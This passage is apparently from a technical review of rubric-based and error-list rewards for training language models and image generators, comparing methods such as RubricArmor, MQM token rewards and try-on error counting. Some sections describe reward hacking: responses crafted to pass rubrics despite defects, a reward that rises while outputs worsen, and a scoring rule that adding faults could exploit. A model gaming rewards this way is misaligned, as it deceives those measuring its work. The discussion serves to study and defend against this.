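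In the DR-Rubric method, a model first searches over several rounds for relevant facts, requirements on the answer's structure, and common mistakes, with later searches building on what earlier ones found. It then turns its findings into yes-or-no criteria, which can be requirements or prohibitions. One example from the paper is that a response should not claim that standard attention, a component of language models, takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. The reward is the share of criteria the response meets, with all criteria weighted equally.

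Mei and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to use search tools, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 prompts. With rubrics from GPT-5, the model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, which both test research-style answers, beating the best competing systems of about the same size by 3.8 and 3.2 points. With rubrics from Gemini, it scored 40.0 on LocalSearchBench, a lead of 2.9 points.

DR-Rubric used less training data than the competing systems, which used between 16,000 and 90,000 examples. But the systems also differed in their starting models and training methods, and this comparison can't separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of having GPT-5 write the rubrics. The more informative result is that the trained model could take over writing the rubrics. After three rounds, it scored 78.0 on MMLU-Pro and 85.3 on MMLU, two broad knowledge tests, and did better on the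 knowledge and reasoning tests than the version trained on GPT-5's rubrics. The first round improved reasoning but worsened performance on the research tasks, and later rounds recovered some of that loss.

DR-Rubric's hidden reference consists of the documents its search finds and a model's judgment of which parts matter. For the bicarbonate question, a search could find clinical guidelines and perhaps a range of acceptable doses, which would be better than one writer's 150 mEq. But an outdated guideline would lead to an outdated criterion. The method also needs relevant documents to exist, and there are none on how a given dress should drape on a given customer.

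Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, start from a document instead. Their method, POP, uses one model in every role:

1. The model reads a passage, such as part of a medical article, and writes a question about it and a reference response.
2. It answers the question 32 times without seeing the passage.
3. It writes a rubric of up to five criteria, this time with access to the passage, the reference response and the answers.
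4. It grades each answer from 0 to 2 on every criterion, and DPO trains on the best and worst answers.

The method relies on the model having more information when it grades than when it answers. A 7B model may fail to produce a fact about a rare disease, but it can check an answer against a passage that contains the fact. Huang and colleagues also drop pairs of answers whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that the model doesn't just learn to write longer answers.

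They tested POP on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and on the version already trained to follow instructions:

| Test | Base model | After POP | Instruct model | After POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions (500 from HealthBench) | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative writing | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| Following exact constraints (IFEval) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

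The scores rose in every case, but not all of the gains are convincing. Both creative-writing gains are less than twice their standard error, as is the gain of 0.8 points on health questions for the instruct model. (Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Liu and colleagues report 21.6 for this instruct model on HealthBench, and Huang and colleagues report 40.4 on their sample.)

A response can apparently be useful for grading even when it isn't good enough to imitate. POP has two hidden references, the passage and the response that the model writes from it. Training the base model to copy those responses lowered its health score to 25.9, while using them to help write rubrics raised it to 29.6. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that copying expert answers did far worse than using them to write rubrics.

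In health, the passage contains facts that an answer should get right, but in creative writing the passages are book abstracts, which don't determine what a good story would be. Huang and colleagues ask the model to draw on the abstract when it describes criteria such as creativity, but the abstract gives much weaker guidance than a fact that can be checked.

### Attacking the rubric before training

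In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a rubric written from the prompt alone and look for ways to cheat it. In one example, the rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, finds such gaps by trying to exploit them. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect. A second model confirms that it gets full marks, and a third confirms that the defect is real and makes the response much worse. A repair model then rewrites the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still in place. This continues for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a change.

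Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, counting how often the better answer scored higher. Rubrics written directly from the prompt by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 70.1%. The best competing method, ChasingTail, which refines rubrics using existing responses, reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since on one benchmark the average length grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

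When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response, accuracy fell to 71.7%, and on one set of difficult chat questions it fell below that of the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize valid responses, so asking a model to criticize its own rubric may reintroduce criteria that are too specific.

They also trained three models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, adjusted for length:

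| Model | Before training | Rubrics written directly | ChasingTail | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. It led ChasingTail by a modest 0.5 to 1.8 points in this table. Directly written rubrics also improved all three models on this measure, so even unrepaired rubrics written without a reference gave a usable training signal.

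In place of a reference answer, RubricArmor relies on the knowledge of the model that confirms the defects. That knowledge has to include, for example, that Paris is in Europe or that 780 mEq is too much to give at once. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors can carry over into the repaired rubric. Their results with other rubric writers suggest that this knowledge matters a great deal. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unrepaired rubrics judged 83.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's repaired rubrics. On RM-Bench, another set of answer pairs, the two scored about the same.

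The attacker, the defect checker, the repairer and the reviewer all run on the same model. If that model is wrong about bicarbonate dosing, the attacker is unlikely to write a response that exposes the error, and the defect checker could reject a correct objection.

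## Listing errors and converting the list into a reward

Rubric writers who have no reference answer struggle to say what a good output contains. People who evaluate translations have the same difficulty, because two good translators rarely produce the same text. Many of them mark the errors in a translation instead of describing a correct one.

The standard scheme for listing and scoring translation errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator highlights each span of words that contains an error and labels it with a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The score is the sum of the errors' severity weights. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard weights as 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

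Suppose the original sentence says that a woman was born in southern Turkey, and a translation reads "The man was born in south Turkey". "Man" is a major error because it changes who the sentence is about. "South Turkey" is a minor error because it is clumsy but clear. The major error adds 5 points and the minor error adds 1, so the translation scores 6, where lower is better. Both errors and their severities come from an example in *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026); the rest of the sentence is invented. "The woman was born in southern Turkey" and "The woman was born in the south of Turkey" would both score 0, and the annotator can score them without an ideal translation for comparison.

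### Penalizing individual words

Human annotators are too slow to score every output during training, so Ramos and colleagues used xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severities. They gave each word a reward, and all the words in a span got the same one. Under the standard weights, "man" gets −5, "south" and "Turkey" get −1 each, and the other words get 0. This differs slightly from MQM, which would deduct 1 for the whole phrase "south Turkey", because the penalty now grows with the length of the error.

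They trained with PPO, a method older than GRPO, and adapted it so that each token has its own advantage. Training can then discourage "man" without also discouraging "born". Standard GRPO would give both words the same advantage, as *PAMT* (2026) notes.

The most useful comparison is with a baseline that used the same kind of error predictions but averaged them into one reward for the whole translation. These are scores on COMET22, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference (higher is better), for a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters:

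| Translation task | Fine-tuning only | Errors averaged into one reward | Errors penalized word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| German to English | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| English to French | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| French to English | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |

Averaging the errors into one number removed nearly all of the benefit. This matters for image generation, where each image usually gets a single reward.

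COMET22 belongs to the same family of measures as xCOMET, so the two could share some mistakes. BLEURT, from a different family, showed the same pattern. But chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters, fell by about seven points on both French tasks. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training favored tokens over character-level accuracy, but that doesn't really explain why word overlap rose at the same time.

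Word-level rewards have less of an advantage in human ratings. Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. They gave the model trained with word-level rewards 66.9 and 56.1, and the model trained on xCOMET's ordinary overall score 66.8 and 57.6, which is a tie. On a newer test with longer passages and a stronger base model, word-level rewards led by 2.3 points, with the clearest gains on the longest passages. This is to be expected, because the longer the passage, the more words could be responsible for a low overall score.

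The average reward also rose more steadily during training. Ramos and colleagues caution that the two kinds of reward are on different scales, so the curves are not directly comparable.

### The same errors with different weights

Ramos and colleagues also tried five ways of turning severities into rewards, using the English-to-French task. The model scored 84.93 on COMET22 before any fine-tuning and 86.01 after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows what happened when word-level training followed:

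| Rewards | Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only one of the five clearly beat fine-tuning, and the worst left the model worse than when it started. All five used the same error finder, so the differences came only from the choice of numbers.

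Ramos and colleagues attribute their version's success to the gradual steps between its numbers. This can't be the full explanation, because the numbers in the reversed version also change by factors of two, and that version brought no gain. Unlike the reversed version, the successful one gives every word a positive reward and makes the largest drop between a correct word and a minor error. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these properties, and it covers only one language pair.

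### Error rewards since 2024

Google used this approach to train a set of openly released translation models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on four years of human MQM annotations so that it could mark errors without a reference translation. The team converted the marks into token-level rewards with the default MQM weights. A second judge marked phrases that a native speaker would not use. The team added these rewards to several scores for the whole output, including a learned quality score and overlap with a reference translation.

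Professional translators then marked errors in the outputs for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model had a clearly lower error score on seven pairs than Gemma 3, the model it started from. From English to Marathi, for example, the score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The two models were about even on the two pairs with German as the target language. From Japanese to English, the score worsened from 11.6 to 13.4 because TranslateGemma mistranslated more names.

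This is good evidence that the whole recipe works, since the translators' marks were independent of the reward. It is much weaker evidence for error-based rewards, because TranslateGemma also used new fine-tuning data and several other rewards, and the team doesn't report results without the error marks. It shows that default MQM weights can be part of a successful system, even though Ramos and colleagues found no gain from those weights alone.

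Other papers focus on the error finder itself. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) trains one with reinforcement learning, giving partial credit when its predicted error types overlap with the annotated ones. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) writes MQM rubrics for each case to help detect error spans.

Automatic evaluators have plenty of room for improvement. In an English-to-German test, the best system in *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* reached a correlation of 0.29 with human marks on individual words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that averaging scores with equal weight for every segment, however many errors it contains, can overstate the performance of an evaluator that misses many errors, so it also reports the share of serious errors the evaluator finds.

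*Better Literary Translation* (2026) trains with GRPO on a learned overall score plus word overlap with a reference translation, rather than on a list of errors.

### Listing errors in clothing images

Ikezogwo and colleagues applied the idea to virtual try-on as explicit error counting (EEC). For each generated image, GPT-5-mini lists every distinct error it finds in the garment area, along with any obvious damage elsewhere. It sorts these errors into the five aspects described earlier, from garment transfer to source integrity. Each error gets a short label and a weight. An error that seriously damages the result, such as a missing sleeve or the wrong type of garment, has weight 1. Lesser errors have weights close to 0.1.

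In the main text, the score for aspect *a* is a decreasing function *g* of the total weight:

$$R_a = g\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n_a} w_k\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of errors listed for that aspect and *w* is an error's weight. Ikezogwo and colleagues don't specify *g*, but any decreasing function has the desired property that another error never raises the score.

Equation 20 in the appendix is more specific, and it is a different rule. It first averages the weights to get a penalty for each aspect, written here as *P*, and then subtracts the mean penalty from 1:

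$$P_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{k=1}^{n_a} w_k \qquad\qquad R = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5} P_a$$

Dividing by the number of errors means that the formula no longer counts them. The table compares the two rules for a single aspect:

| Errors listed | Total weight | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten minor | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| One major | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One major and nine minor | 1.9 | 0.19 |

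Under the averaging rule, an image with one missing sleeve has a penalty of 1 for garment transfer. If the image also has nine small faults in the same aspect, the penalty falls to 0.19. With no errors in the other four aspects, the overall reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96. A model trained on this reward could therefore increase it by adding small faults to an aspect that already has a serious one.

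Averaging may just be a misprint. The appendix calls the result a "raw error count", and a later passage cites the same equation for another error count and then defines that count as a sum. The group of images of the sheer brown dress also points toward a sum. Five of the eight images had these error counts and rewards:

| Errors listed | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.874 |
| 11 | 0.308 |
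| 15 | 0.057 |
| 17 | 0.000 |

The rewards fall steadily as the counts rise. They are close to 1 minus the count divided by 17, which gives 1.00, 0.88, 0.35, 0.12 and 0. Averaging could produce a reward of 0 only if the judge had listed errors in all five aspects and given each of the 17 errors the full weight of 1. That is possible, but summing seems more likely.

Still, Ikezogwo and colleagues don't make clear whether they averaged the weights or summed them, which limits what their result proves. Their model was no better after training with EEC, and they blame noisy error lists. The formula could have caused much of the failure if they averaged the weights, whereas noisy lists are a better explanation if they summed them, though the choice of *g* and of the weights would still matter. The translation results show that poorly chosen numbers can ruin training even when the error finder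 is good enough to help.

### How much the lists vary

The lists were noisy. At step 40 of training, EEC listed no errors for 24.5% of the images and as many as 26 for others. With 12 images per prompt, about three on average would have an empty list and share a perfect score.

Some of those images may have been nearly flawless, but the judge can also return an empty list because it missed an error, as it did with the sheer dress's missing sleeves. Ikezogwo and colleagues' selection method would make such mistakes more harmful, because they trained the model on only the four highest-reward and four lowest-reward images from each group of 12. An image with a wrongly empty list would almost always be among those eight.

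The judge's standard for what counts as an error seems to change from one image to the next, so that it sometimes leaves out small faults altogether and sometimes lists every wrinkle. Occasional oversights are a less likely explanation for so many empty lists. Suppose every image had five real errors and the judge missed each one independently. It would have to miss each error about three times in four to return an empty list 24.5% of the time. A judge that missed so much would be unlikely to list 26 errors in another image.

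Ikezogwo and colleagues also note that the judge may list one fault twice in different words, such as "halo at sleeve" and "bright edge on arm", and the formula then counts it twice. They conclude that explicit lists are too brittle to train on.

But one of the paper's results suggests that asking for a list doesn't cause the noise. In implicit error counting (IEC), the paper's preferred method, the prompt still asks the judge for a list of errors, but the reward uses only the scores the judge gives for each aspect. At step 40, the typical image had five errors, 90% of images had six or fewer, the maximum was 10, and no image had zero. The judge was GPT-5-mini in both cases.

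The comparison is imperfect because the two methods had been training separate models for 40 steps, so the judge saw different images. A steady count may also be inaccurate. The IEC prompt names five aspects, and a judge that usually listed one error for each would produce a median of five whatever the image. But if the same judge can produce steady lists under one prompt and erratic ones under another, the instructions are at least partly responsible.

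Translation gives further reason to doubt that explicit lists are the problem, since both Ramos and colleagues and the TranslateGemma team trained on them successfully. Their error finders were also far from perfect, if the correlation of 0.29 is any guide. Several differences could explain why their training coped with the noise:

- The error finders were specialists. Google's had learned from thousands of human judgments what counts as an error and how serious it is, while GPT-5-mini had only a prompt.
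- Translation errors have a place in the text. If a judge marks "man" twice under different names, a program can see that both marks cover the same word. EEC's labels have no coordinates, so a program has only the wording to go on.
- A false mark does less damage. Wrongly marking "born" mostly affects the reward for that word. In EEC, one false or missing entry changes the reward for the whole image and can change its rank in the group.

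The second judge in TranslateGemma is a partial exception to the first point, because it was a general model that marked spans with only a prompt and no special training. Nobody has reported how much it contributed.

So the problem is probably more with how a general judge used its lists than with lists themselves. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by having the judge add a severity to each error it lists under the IEC prompt, then training on the weighted sum. If that worked about as well as training on IEC's own scores, it would show that explicit lists are usable.

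### Sharing one list across images

Ikezogwo and colleagues did find a way to make explicit lists more consistent, but they used it to evaluate models and not to train them. In cascaded error counting, or CEC, the judge looks at several images made from the same person and garment, and all of them share one vocabulary of errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge examines a small block of images together. It lists the errors in each one, with a label of at most eight words and a severity of major or minor, and also lists the errors that are typical of the block.
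2. A program standardizes the labels by removing capitals and punctuation and replacing synonyms, so that "haloing" becomes "halo". It merges duplicates into a shared pool. If two entries disagree on severity, it keeps the more serious one.
3. The judge goes back to the same images with the pool and its earlier lists. It adds anything it missed and rewords its labels to match the pool.
4. The judge examines the remaining blocks once each, using the pool and adding new labels only when necessary.

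The score is a weighted sum of the errors, with 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the same ratio as in MQM. Lower scores are better. One training run's best score was 4.80, slightly less than the weight of one major error per image.

For the sheer dress, the pool would contain "missing long sleeves" because the judge found that fault in other images. This entry would prompt the judge to check the sleeves when it returned to the image with the empty list. Adding the missing sleeves as a major error would give that image a score of 5. The image with the sleeves and two smaller faults would score 2 if both were minor, so the two images would be ranked correctly.

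A shared pool can also spread mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports a crooked neckline in one image, the label enters the pool and may lead the judge to report the same error wrongly in other images. An optional second pass over all the images can catch errors the first pass missed, but it adds to this risk because it keeps every error reported in either pass, including false alarms.

Translation researchers have studied a similar risk in people. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), human raters revise error marks already made by another person or an automatic system. To test whether raters accept earlier marks too readily, the researchers added false ones by choosing one or two words at random that no earlier rater had marked and labeling them major errors. Similarly, adding a false label to CEC's pool and counting how many images acquire it would show how readily the judge accepts false labels.

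In a small human study, CEC picked people's favorite image more often than direct scoring or a rubric did, so it is a little surprising that it wasn't used in training. GRPO only needs to compare images from the same prompt, which is what CEC is designed to do. The compute required may not be prohibitive. With blocks of four, CEC would need four requests for a group of 12 images, two for the first block and one for each of the other two. EEC needs 12 requests, although each CEC request would be longer because it includes more images.

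## Which reward stays stable during training

Every judge makes some random errors, and the same amount of random error does more damage when the outputs in a group are nearly alike. A simple model shows how much more. Suppose each reward is the output's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Let *q* be the standard deviation of true quality within the group, and *n* the standard deviation of the errors. Variances of independent quantities add, so the rewards have a standard deviation of √(*q*² + *n*²). The covariance between reward and quality is *q*², because the errors contribute nothing to it. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

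$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{reward}, \text{quality}) = \frac{q^2}{q\,\sqrt{q^2+n^2}} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+n^2}}$$

In the table, the noise stays at 0.06 while the outputs become more alike. The last column assumes that quality and noise are both normally distributed.

| Quality spread *q* | Correlation with quality | Share of reward variance that is noise | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
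| 0.17 | 0.94 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 26% | 17% |
| 0.06 | 0.71 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 80% | 35% |

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are about as large in the last row as in the first, and the updates don't shrink as noise accounts for more of the difference between rewards. If the model's outputs converge during training, a judge with constant accuracy becomes less useful.

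The formula covers only random errors, which mostly slow training down. If a judge consistently rewards the wrong qualities, its scores can correlate highly with its own past scores and still train the model toward those qualities.

Ikezogwo and colleagues measured the within-group standard deviation of scores from implicit error counting (IEC). It ranged from 0.102 to 0.170 for garment transfer, depending on the stage of training, and from 0.060 to 0.074 for source integrity. These figures include the judge's noise, so they are not *q*. In terms of the measured spread *s*, the correlation is √(1 − *n*²/*s*²). With noise of 0.04, it would be 0.97 at a spread of 0.17 and 0.75 at a spread of 0.06. With noise of 0.06, a spread of 0.06 in the source-integrity scores would be entirely noise. Nobody has reported the noise for this judge, although one could measure it by scoring the same images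 several times.

Ikezogwo and colleagues use the small spread in source integrity scores to explain why IEC beat rubrics by only 0.6% on that aspect. Their conclusion holds because the reward is the average of five aspect scores, and the aspect that varies least has the least influence on the average. They give a slightly different reason, that a small standard deviation gives a small advantage. That would be wrong if source integrity were the whole reward, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantages bigger.

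### Reading the try-on curves

Ikezogwo and colleagues plotted the reward during training for four methods and read the curves as a clear win for IEC. In their account, IEC improved smoothly. Direct scoring and Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) were noisier, and explicit error counting (EEC) got worse early on. RaR peaked near step 40 and later collapsed. They give these changes in reward, compared with the average of the first five steps:

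| Training reward | Change at step 60 | Change at the last logged step |
|---|---|---|
| IEC | +0.018 | +0.018 |
| RaR | +0.044 | −0.160 |
| Direct scoring | not given | −0.014 |

At step 60, RaR's reward had risen by more than IEC's. RaR collapsed later, but there is probably no IEC data from that period, since IEC's two figures are identical and the detailed analysis of its logs stops at step 60. Ikezogwo and colleagues call IEC the only method still above its starting reward at the end of the run, but they seem to compare runs that ended at different steps. It is therefore unclear whether IEC would also have collapsed after step 60.

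The plotting also partly explains the smoothness. The curves are exponential moving averages with a factor of 0.99. If that is the weight on the previous value, as it usually is in such plots, the starting value still has 55% of the weight at step 60. A smoothed curve rises whenever the raw reward is above it, even if the raw reward is falling.

The raw scores did fall. All five of IEC's aspect scores peaked near step 40, with these gains over the start of training:

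- garment transfer: 0.110
- attribute preservation: 0.090
- realism: 0.087
- lighting: 0.036
- source integrity: 0.022

By step 60, realism had dropped back to its starting level, and lighting was 0.015 below its own. This seems inconsistent with the description of IEC's improvement as monotonic.

Ikezogwo and colleagues also describe the plotted rewards as calibrated, meaning that they rescaled each group's rewards around the group's median. Their formula measures each image's distance from the median relative to the group's typical deviation, and converts the result to a score between 0.05 and 1. An image at the median always gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, whatever its quality. The calibrated curve would therefore stay flat even if training improved every image by the same amount.

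The average calibrated reward mostly reflects how lopsided the scores are within a group. Suppose eight of 12 images tie and the other four score lower. The typical deviation from the median is then zero, so the formula treats any gap as very large, giving about 0.525 to each of the eight and about 0.05 to each of the four. The average is 0.367, which is 0.158 below the value for the median image. This gap is almost exactly the size of RaR's collapse, and it could appear even while all 12 images were improving. There is no evidence that this happened, but the curve is consistent with it.

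The plotted values may be raw rather than calibrated. Ikezogwo and colleagues caution that the rewards have different magnitudes because the reward functions differ, and calibration would remove most of such a difference. Raw values would track the judge's opinion of absolute quality, but they would also make IEC look worse. Its five aspect scores were up by an average of 0.069 at their peak, and its reward was up by only 0.018 at step 60, so it would have lost about three-quarters of its gain in 20 steps.

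Cascaded error counting (CEC) is a better test, because a larger judge applied it to the finished images and it played no part in the reward. These are the scores when the garment picture shows the item laid flat (lower is better):

| Training reward | Before reinforcement learning | Step 40 | Step 60 | Increase from step 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC | 6.02 | 4.80 | 5.31 | 0.51 |
| RaR | 6.02 | 5.06 | 5.60 | 0.54 |

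IEC had fewer errors at both steps, so it was probably the better reward. But the two methods got worse by nearly the same amount after step 40. IEC gave back 42% of its improvement and RaR gave back 56%, which is a modest difference between single training runs. (The 4.80 may also be unreliable. The same number appears elsewhere in the paper as IEC's score when training used all 12 images in each group instead of eight. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up.)

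The case against EEC is stronger because both the training curve and the final images show poor results. EEC's reward fell early in training. With flat garment pictures, its final CEC score was 6.03, level with the model before reinforcement learning. With pictures of the garment on another person, the score worsened from 5.49 to 5.72. The share of images with an empty error list rose from between 12% and 16% early in training to 24.5% around step 40, then fell to 14.2% at step 60.

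### A changing judge or changing images

The judge's verdicts on individual rubric criteria also moved a great deal during the RaR run:

| Stage of training | Share of criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
| Step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the reward itself shifted because the same judge gave different verdicts at different times on outputs of similar quality. Such a shift would be a serious fault in rubric rewards, but the judge was GPT-5-mini throughout, and it has no memory of the images it scored earlier. OpenAI could have changed the model without notice, a risk the researchers raise, but it would be odd for such changes to coincide with the peak and decline of one training run.

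A simpler explanation is that the images got better and then got worse. CEC supports this, since RaR's error score rose from 5.06 to 5.60 between steps 40 and 60. According to the larger judge, then, the images at those two steps differed in quality.

Chance may also have contributed. Each step's average covers 24 images, apparently from only three prompts, since training kept eight images per prompt. Each prompt has its own rubric, so a few hard garments or strict rubrics could noticeably raise the failure rate.

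Rescoring saved images would largely show whether the images changed or the judge was inconsistent. The judge would rescore the images from steps 40 and 60 in random order, using the original rubrics. If it again failed 3% of the criteria at step 40 and 15% at step 60, the images must have changed. If the two rates were about equal, the judge must have been inconsistent.

### Criteria that every output meets

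A failure rate of 3% is itself a problem, because most criteria then no longer distinguish one image from another, which is called saturation. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, calling a single criterion saturated when every output in the group gets full credit for it. For example, a criterion that rewards naming non-contrast CT might separate good answers about a ureteric stone from bad ones early in training. Once the model names it every time, the criterion has no effect on the advantages.

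The try-on rubric for the sheer brown dress was partly saturated from the start. Ikezogwo and colleagues count 19 generic checks among its 37 criteria, such as the absence of ghosting or duplicated limbs, and every image passed them. They say these checks dilute the signal. Dilution alone would do no harm in GRPO, because criteria that every image passes shrink both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor.

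Saturated checks add noise to the reward because the judge still makes errors on them, even though they no longer provide information. Suppose the judge wrongly fails each of the 19 checks 2% of the time. With equal weights, the number of wrongly failed checks has a standard deviation of about 0.6. That is more than half the effect of a real fault that makes an image fail one criterion.

A criterion that every output fails doesn't affect the advantages either, but it is worth keeping because it describes something the model hasn't learned yet and will affect the advantages as soon as one output passes. Tian and colleagues therefore keep such criteria when each prompt has its own rubric. When many prompts share one rubric, they rewrite criteria that are too hard as simpler requirements that an output can meet first.

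### Rules for revising a rubric

If criteria become less useful as the model improves, developers can write new ones during training. Several recent methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much of the old rubric they keep.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited answers to research questions. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a set of criteria for each question, and these stay in place throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the sampled answers and the material retrieved for them, then writes additional criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't cover yet, while negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

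After each round of scoring, the method deletes any additional criteria on which all the answers tied. Of the rest, it keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation, up to a fixed number.

This removes saturated criteria quickly, but it can also favor noisy ones. Under the noise formula, a criterion's measured spread is √(*q*² + *n*²), so noise raises its rank just as real differences do. A vague criterion that the judge scores almost at random could displace a clear one on which the answers differ only a little.

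Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, add safeguards against this. One model both answers the questions and writes the criteria. For each group of eight answers, it writes four candidate lists of new criteria, and training rewards a list on three grounds:

1. **Validity.** A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that contain factual errors, make unsupported demands or repeat existing ones.
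2. **Separation.** More of the criteria should give different scores to different answers.
3. **Agreement.** The list's scores should correlate with the average scores from the other lists.

Agreement helps with noise because random errors in one list's scores are unlikely to match those in another's. It doesn't help with a mistake that all four lists share, which they can because the same model wrote them. The list with the highest agreement supplies new criteria to a memory that holds up to 10 per question. Saturated criteria are removed, and the original rubric never changes.

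RARE removes criteria more selectively. Its main version, which revises a separate rubric for each prompt, replaces a criterion only if all eight outputs met it in full, and replaces at most three at a time. GPT-5.4 compares the outputs, looks for a difference in quality that the remaining criteria don't measure, and writes a replacement with the same maximum score. Before the model updates, the judge scores the same eight outputs on the replacement, leaving their scores on the other criteria unchanged.

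Tian and colleagues give an example from scripts for short videos. All eight scripts contained the elements that the user had asked for, so the criterion for including them was saturated. The replacement criterion was whether the story explains its events. One script got full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it presented its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

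*MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the requirements the same but changes their weights and wording. Fan and Yoon wanted to correct what they call vacuous credit, where a judge passes a criterion even though the response lacks the required content. When they deleted the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In their training runs with these judges, the reward rose while a panel of three stronger models gave the responses lower and lower scores.

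Their method trains for a while with a fixed rubric, then pauses to revise it. It first groups criteria of the same importance that depend on the facts of the prompt in the same way, and adjusts each group's weight:

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L}), \qquad w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}$$

Here *L_g* is the group's failure rate, *L̄* is the average over groups, *η* is the step size, and *ω* is the starting weight for that level of importance. A group gains weight if the model fails it more often than average, and loses weight otherwise. Limits on *τ* prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

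The method may then reword an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The method accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate check confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. The judge must also score whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest score counts.

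### How much revision adds

The table compares fixed and revised rubrics within each study. The scores come from different tests, so only the differences between the last two columns are meaningful.

| Method of revision | Test | Fixed rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu's rule, adapted by Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 71.98 | 70.37 |
| Criteria from a separate, untrained 8B model | Five text benchmarks | 52.90 | 53.19 |
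| Criteria from a separate, untrained 14B model | Five text benchmarks | 59.05 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric, 8B | Five text benchmarks | 52.90 | 56.28 |
| EvoRubric, 14B | Five text benchmarks | 59.05 | 61.13 |
| RARE, criteria about flaws | Video scripts | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| MetaRubric, 4B | Hard subset of HealthBench | 10.56 | 13.02 |

Revising the rubric is not enough on its own. In one study, DR Tulu's revision rule did worse than keeping the rubric fixed, and in another, a model with no training in writing criteria gained almost nothing.

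The first row is an unfair test of DR Tulu because a competing team adapted its rule to scriptwriting, which doesn't use the search results that inform the rule's criteria. In DR Tulu's own setting, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. But that gain came from the whole reinforcement-learning stage, which also included rewards for format, searching and citations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of revising the rubric.

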